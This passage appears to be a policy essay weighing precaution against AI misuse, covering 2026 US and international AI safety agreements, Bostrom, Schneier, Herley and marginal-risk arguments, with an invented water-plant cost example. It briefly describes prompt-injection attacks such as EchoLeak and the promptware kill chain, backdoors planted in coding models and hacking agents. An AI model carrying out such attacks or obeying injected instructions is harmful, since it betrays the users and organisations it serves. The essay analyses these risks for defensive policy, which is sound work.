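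The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for security review before release, because of fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness, then cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for that period in their release schedules. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that by August, smaller AI companies were complaining that the government was not publishing its rules. They could hardly plan for rules they had not seen, whereas their larger rivals had been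 at the meetings.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
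3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest.

The signatories did not agree on a level of danger at which they would withhold a model. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC might punish a company that breaks a public promise, and welcomes the flexibility of letting each company choose its auditor. A sceptic would see that choice as a weakness, since an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Cato also objects that the accord does not make clear when and on what grounds the government may intervene.

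The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these commitments into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

In November, Canada joined a French-led declaration in which governments and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share warnings of serious cyber incidents and losses of control. They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make companies' alarming claims easier to compare. The declaration isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can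 it do?* that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

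## When a worst case is a good reason for caution

Companies and governments imposed most of these restrictions before anyone could show how likely the feared attacks were. Whether that was sensible depends partly on the evidence and partly on the decision rule used when the odds are unclear. The *precautionary principle* is a family of such rules that call for protection before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Stricter versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe.

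Stern and Wiener's *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006) treats a measure as more precautionary the earlier it comes and the more tightly it controls the risk. By that standard, Anthropic's weapons classifiers for Claude Opus 4 were very early but fairly mild, since they blocked only a narrow range of requests. Any rule also has to balance two kinds of mistake, because reducing one generally increases the other. A government makes a false negative when it ignores a danger that turns out to be real, and a false positive when it acts against a danger that turns out to be imaginary.

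### Opponents who look for the weak point

Engineers can use weather records to plan for the wind on a bridge, but attackers are harder to plan for because they look for weak points. A company that secures nine of its ten entrances may be no safer, since an attacker can use the tenth. A textbook quoted in Herley (2016), *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, therefore warns designers that an intruder "must be expected to use any available means of penetration". Past attacks are also a poor guide if attackers change their methods whenever the old ones stop working. Stern and Wiener make a similar point about terrorism, and complain that risk analysts too often ignore how people respond to a new safety measure.

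The textbook also claims that attackers will use any means they can. According to Herley, people usually justify this by saying that many computer attacks cost almost nothing. That justification fits the hacker whose AI agents attacked online shops for about $4 each, but not a state that would have to spend years getting a backdoor into a coding model. The claim also depends on the assumption that somebody wants to get in. A bank can safely assume this about its vault, but the assumption is not evidence that anybody wants to cause an epidemic.

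Anyone who relies on this argument also has to apply it to the proposed precaution. An attacker clever enough to find the one unprotected way in is probably clever enough to switch to an open-weight model when a developer blocks access to a closed model, as Anthropic has seen some attackers do. It is inconsistent to assume that attackers adapt when describing the danger but ignore this when estimating the benefits of a restriction.

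### Harm that cannot be undone

People learn a lot about safety from accidents, but only if the accident leaves them able to do better next time. Microsoft could repair Copilot after researchers found EchoLeak. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and no later repair helps people who have died in an epidemic. It makes sense to risk a temporary mistake rather than a permanent one, even when both are equally likely. An unnecessary three-month delay loses three months of use, but weights released unwisely remain available as long as anyone keeps a copy.

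Inaction can cause permanent harm too. If a restriction delays a vaccine, people may die waiting for it. Some precautions are also hard to reverse, especially those that give a government new surveillance powers. And much of the harm that attackers do with AI can be at least partly repaired, because banks can refund fraud victims and companies can restore their backups. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason for a delay with an end date and a plan to learn something in the meantime, but a much weaker reason for a permanent ban.

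### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A rare motive can still be dangerous if enough people have the means to act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds a general argument on this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Humanity has drawn many white balls (beneficial inventions) and some grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful), but no black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

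Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he thinks this was luck. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in some fundamental ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

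Bostrom considers the world vulnerable because police cannot reliably stop every small group, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary enormously. A few people, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. The danger grows as more people gain the means to cause mass destruction, even if nobody becomes more hostile. For illustration, if one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and 1,000 people chosen at random have the means, the chance that at least one of them wants to cause mass destruction is about 0.1%. If a million people have the means, the chance is 63%, and if ten million do, it is almost certain.

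A technology that does more damage in a single attack can threaten the world even if it is harder to use. Bostrom thinks the world might survive a technology that let five semi-skilled people build one crude nuclear bomb in a year. It probably wouldn't survive for long if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that invention is not a blind draw, because new technologies develop out of existing ones, and that researchers could map dangerous lines of development before anyone reaches them. Such a map would be useful, but AI has been hard to predict even a few months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest simulated network, but two did.

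Ćirković also denies that the apocalyptic residual is a fixed group. People join it because of what happens to them, and he thinks limiting totalitarian movements and governments would make it smaller. His main illustration comes from a novel, *The Three-Body Problem*, so the link to totalitarianism needs better evidence. Even without that link, if the number of people who want mass death can change, reducing it is an alternative to restricting what everyone else can do.

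The arithmetic also assumes that the people who gain the means are a random sample. If those who want mass death are less likely than others to have the patience and practical skill an attack requires, the chances of an attack are lower. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no clear sign that mid-2025 models removed the need for such skill. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is a good reason to track how many people could carry out a catastrophic attack and to act before that number jumps, but only evidence about a particular AI model can show whether that model would make it jump.

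### Precautions can have worst cases of their own

Bostrom thinks general protection against black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. A government with that system could use it to crush its opponents permanently, which is also a worst case. He also mentions narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy DNA synthesis machines.

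The security specialist Bruce Schneier objects to the whole style of reasoning. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and "then acting as if it were a certainty". He makes four objections:

- It counts only half of the costs and benefits, because it ignores what people lose by being careful.
- It demands proof that the nightmare is impossible, which nobody can supply.
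- It can support opposite conclusions. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without one a country might run out of power and descend into anarchy.
- It rewards ignorance, since people can fill any gap in their knowledge with something frightening.

Schneier concludes that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. With AI, it's hard to say who that is, because a developer who releases a powerful model is changing things, but so is a government that restricts a model people already use. His rule would put the burden on the developer before release and on the government afterwards, although the model might be equally dangerous in both cases.

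When Schneier posted the essay on his blog as *Worst-Case Thinking*, readers raised other difficulties. One argued that people don't know the odds of unique events, and that an invented probability can be worse than admitting ignorance. His example was the bankers who had recently priced mortgage investments with elegant but unrealistic mathematics. Another pointed to the oil spill then under way in the Gulf of Mexico, where he thought an industry had dismissed a disaster that was perhaps inevitable. These are good reasons to examine extreme outcomes, but they don't justify treating those outcomes as certain, which is what Schneier criticizes.

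In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, long safety trials for a new drug protect patients from side effects, but other patients may die before the drug arrives. Similarly, keeping a hacking model from everyone denies criminals a tool, but it also leaves defenders without one while another developer's model finds the same flaws.

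A defender of precaution can reply that the risks on the two sides are rarely equal. A few months of slower software repairs are bad, but an epidemic is much worse. Sunstein accepts part of this, and proposes replacing the precautionary principle with a narrower one that covers potential catastrophes and still considers the downsides of precautions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which AI risks are serious enough to qualify.

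### What precaution did in counterterrorism

Stern and Wiener test the idea on an example in which governments acted on a worst case. In 2002, the US government adopted a strategy of attacking possible enemies before a threat was imminent, then argued that Iraq had to prove it had no weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener show that officials defended this in almost the same words environmentalists use to defend precaution against pollution. They expected the comparison to make everyone uncomfortable because the political sides were reversed, with the right mostly in favour and the left mostly against.

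They accept that a low probability is no reason to ignore a huge harm. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to an average of 5,000 deaths a year, and they think people might reasonably give even more weight to so many deaths at once. But a precaution deserves credit only for the part of the risk it removes. If a war cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent an average of 500 deaths a year, not 5,000. Stern and Wiener propose comparing everything that changes:

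reduction in the feared risk + side benefits, against costs + new risks

In Iraq, investigators found no such weapons. The US government apparently expected the war to cost less than $100 billion, but direct spending passed $150 billion in just over two years, and terrorists may have gained new recruits and training from the fighting. Smaller precautions can also backfire. If airport security slows air travel enough, more people drive instead, and some of them die in crashes.

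Stern and Wiener think precaution can be justified. They think the war in Afghanistan probably reduced the risk from Al Qaeda, and that a low chance of weapons in Iraq could in principle have justified acting if the expected downsides had been small enough. They want an independent review that makes officials examine the downsides and new risks before acting. The comparison with AI has limits, because delaying a model for three months costs far less than a war and is much easier to reverse. It works better as a warning about measures such as permanent mass surveillance, which are expensive and hard to undo.

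### Claims that no evidence could refute

Suppose a security adviser says that a six-letter password is insecure. If someone breaks into the account, the adviser was right, but if nobody does, the adviser can say that it hasn't happened yet. Herley, who had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, argues that all claims of this form have the same problem. An attack can show that something is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, so none can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary.

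As a result, a new attack, or even an imagined one, can add a precaution to the list, but no event can remove one. The precautions also can't be ranked by importance, because their benefits haven't been measured. Eventually the list becomes absurd. For example, someone who followed the usual advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

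Similarly, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections although it never settled whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. It later dropped its pledge to pause, but not because evidence had shown that pausing was unnecessary. Herley complains about the lack of such evidence.

He gives three good reasons why a missing effect might not refute a precaution. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may ignore a weakness until someone closes an easier way in. And some attacks are so rare that researchers would need to follow millions of people for years to detect a precaution's effect. All three reasons apply to catastrophic misuse of AI, so a few years without a catastrophe after a release are very weak evidence that the release was safe.

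*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful about the same difficulty. It proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do, with each successful attack correcting somebody's belief about what was safe. This works for the claim that a defence is *sufficient*, which Herley agrees an attack can refute, but it doesn't help anyone discover that a defence was unnecessary.

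Herley proposes that people state in advance the conditions under which their precaution should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is no use, because someone can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. "This model doubles the share of novices who complete these laboratory tasks in eight weeks" is much better, since a large enough trial could show that it is wrong.

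### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that people who want to restrict open-weight models should show how much marginal risk the models create. A model that explains how to make a poison, for example, may add little risk if the same explanation is available in a library. To assess marginal risk, they identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that already exist, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could deal with it, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied this method to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that existing research was insufficient to establish the added risk.

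This demand is fair, and it would rule out many alarming demonstrations that have no comparison group. But insufficient evidence of added risk doesn't show that there is none. People who insist on proof of danger before any restriction could cite Hong and colleagues' inconclusive trial, and so could people who insist on proof of safety before any release.

The baseline can also move as new models come out. Suppose ten models are released in succession, and each raises the risk by 10% over the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, yet by the end the risk is about 2.6 times as high (1.1 to the power of 10). A regulator could avoid this problem by also comparing each model with the tools that existed on a fixed date. That comparison shows how much the total risk has grown, while the comparison with current tools shows what restricting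 the latest model could achieve, and the two can easily support different decisions.

### Resilience or restriction

If society can withstand an attack, it matters less who has the tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience rather than on restricting access to powerful models. They point out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a swindler. The email provider, the bank and the person who approves payments are better placed to stop the fraud. Restrictions are also fragile because they have to work on every capable model, whereas attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use.

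Schneier made a similar argument when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. In *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction wouldn't help, because the problem is the general rise in what AI can do rather than any one model. He thought a real solution would require collective action that wasn't possible at the time. A month earlier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) had written that adapting would be hard but that there was no choice.

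Resilience takes time, a weakness its supporters sometimes overlook. Companies need months to repair old software, and a hospital can't double its intensive care beds in a week. A restriction can provide some of that time. Because open-weight models soon catch up, restricting a closed model might give defenders only a few months to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. If they don't use those months, the restriction has achieved very little. OpenAI combined restriction with resilience when it limited its strongest hacking tools and sent the flaws they found to software developers.

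How well resilience works also depends on what the attacker wants. Good backups can undo much of the damage from sabotage, but they can't undo a spy's theft of a drone maker's designs. Mass death is the hardest case, because treatment and public health measures can reduce the number of deaths but can't reverse them. The argument for restriction is therefore strongest where the damage is permanent, few models have the dangerous ability, and defenders have a realistic plan for using the delay.

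### Why Schneier's two positions are compatible

Schneier ridicules worst-case thinking in his 2010 essay, but he also helped write *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which tells defenders to assume that malicious instructions will get into their AI systems. The two positions are compatible because the paper makes this assumption only about the first step of an attack, and describes stopping the later steps as "systematic risk management". The essay objects to assuming that the disaster at the end will happen.

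Suppose an attack has four steps, the first always succeeds, and defences reduce the chance that each later step succeeds to 20%. The attack reaches its goal 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A company that reasons this way might limit what its assistant remembers and which files it can open, but if it treated the final theft as certain, it would have to get rid of the assistant, however useful it was. Schneier and colleagues also had observed cases to support their assumption, and they offer the kill chain as "a tool for structured thinking", not as a prediction that every attack will reach the last step.

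Schneier took much the same approach to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. He took AI's hacking ability seriously but doubted Anthropic's account of what it meant. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) quotes him as calling the company's decision not to release the model "very much a PR play". In the same piece, he describes AI systems as already superhumanly good at finding and exploiting flaws.

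### One invented case under three rules

Suppose a new AI model is good at finding flaws in the software that runs water plants. The worst case is an attack that leaves a large city without clean water for weeks and costs $20 billion. Attackers using existing tools have a 1% chance of doing this in the coming year. The government's best guess is that releasing the model to the public would raise the chance to 1.5%. These figures are invented.

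The government has three options. It can allow general release. It can limit the model to vetted users for a year, which would cost $60 million, mostly because small water companies would have to wait to check their own systems. Or it can allow release but disconnect all plants from outside networks and have staff run them by hand, which would cost $1 billion and make the attack impossible.

| Option | Cost of precaution | Chance of disaster | Average loss | Worst possible loss |
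|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | None | 1.5% | $300 million | $20 billion |
| Vetted users only | $60 million | 1% | $260 million | $20.06 billion |
| Disconnect the plants | $1 billion | 0% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

A government that follows the rule *avoid the worst outcome* looks only at the last column and disconnects the plants, even if the chance of an attack is one in a million. Under this rule, vetting is slightly worse than general release, because the disaster could still happen and the government would also have paid for the vetting. Anyone who uses a worst case to defend a partial restriction is therefore making an argument about odds, and should state them. The rule also gives no reason to disconnect the plants if running them by hand could lead to an equally terrible accident, which is Sunstein's objection.

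A government that wants the *lowest expected loss*, meaning the lowest average across outcomes, chooses vetting. This rule weighs every outcome by its probability, but the answer depends on a guess about how much the model adds to the risk. Vetting is worthwhile if the model adds more than 0.3 percentage points ($60 million divided by $20 billion), but general release is better if it adds 0.2. No experiment could measure a difference that small in the chance of an event that has never happened.

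Under a strict *marginal risk* rule, the government restricts the model only if good evidence shows that it adds enough risk to justify the restriction. If the one available trial suggested some added risk but was too small to be conclusive, the government would allow general release and pay for a better trial. If that trial convincingly supported the estimate of 0.5 points, the government should require vetting under this rule too. So the two rules use the same comparison but differ in what the government should do while the evidence is weak.

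Sometimes a better option than all three is to vet users while studying the risk, then decide whether to continue. Suppose the model is equally likely to add nothing or one percentage point, and a three-month study would settle which. Vetting for those three months costs $15 million. If the study finds the model harmless, the government can release it. Otherwise, the government can continue vetting for the rest of the year for another $45 million. The average cost is $37.5 million, compared with $60 million for vetting all year. Publishing the model's weights immediately, which nobody could reverse, would add an average of $100 million in damage. This example illustrates the argument from irreversibility, which depends on the study actually taking place.

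### Five tests for a worst-case argument

Consider again the proposal to bar AI assistants from reading outside email because of flaws like EchoLeak. A reader could put five questions to this or any similar argument:

1. **Who would do it, and why?** "Bad actors" is not an answer. Here it is an intelligence service that wants secrets, which is entirely believable for a defence contractor and much less so for a plumber. If a scenario has no human attacker, as with a swarm of rogue agents, its author should explain what would lead the system to act that way.

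2. **What could the attacker do already?** Spies have broken into mailboxes for decades without AI assistants, so the risk to weigh is how much easier a flaw like EchoLeak makes it. It also helps to ask what the attacker would do instead if the precaution worked.

3. **What are the odds, and over what period?** A range is fine, and more honest than a single figure. "Could" is not enough, because it covers anything from 50% to one in a billion. Suppose a plumbing company has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $5 million this way. It should pay up to $5,000 a year to remove that risk. A defence contractor with a 5% chance of losing $200 million should pay up to $10 million.

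4. **What does the precaution cost, and who pays?** An assistant that can't read customers' emails is nearly useless to a company that spends its days answering them. The bill should include new risks, such as employees copying the same emails into a chatbot that their employer doesn't control. People who propose a restriction often don't pay for it.

5. **What would count against the claim?** Its author should be able to name a result that would change their mind. For the email ban, it might be a two-year comparison in which similar companies with and without the ban lost correspondence equally often. Because successful spying often stays hidden, the comparison would also need planted test emails to show whether the assistants were still vulnerable.

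Given these figures, the contractor has good reason to keep outside email away from any assistant that can open its secret files. The plumber would do better to install the updates and let the assistant answer customers.
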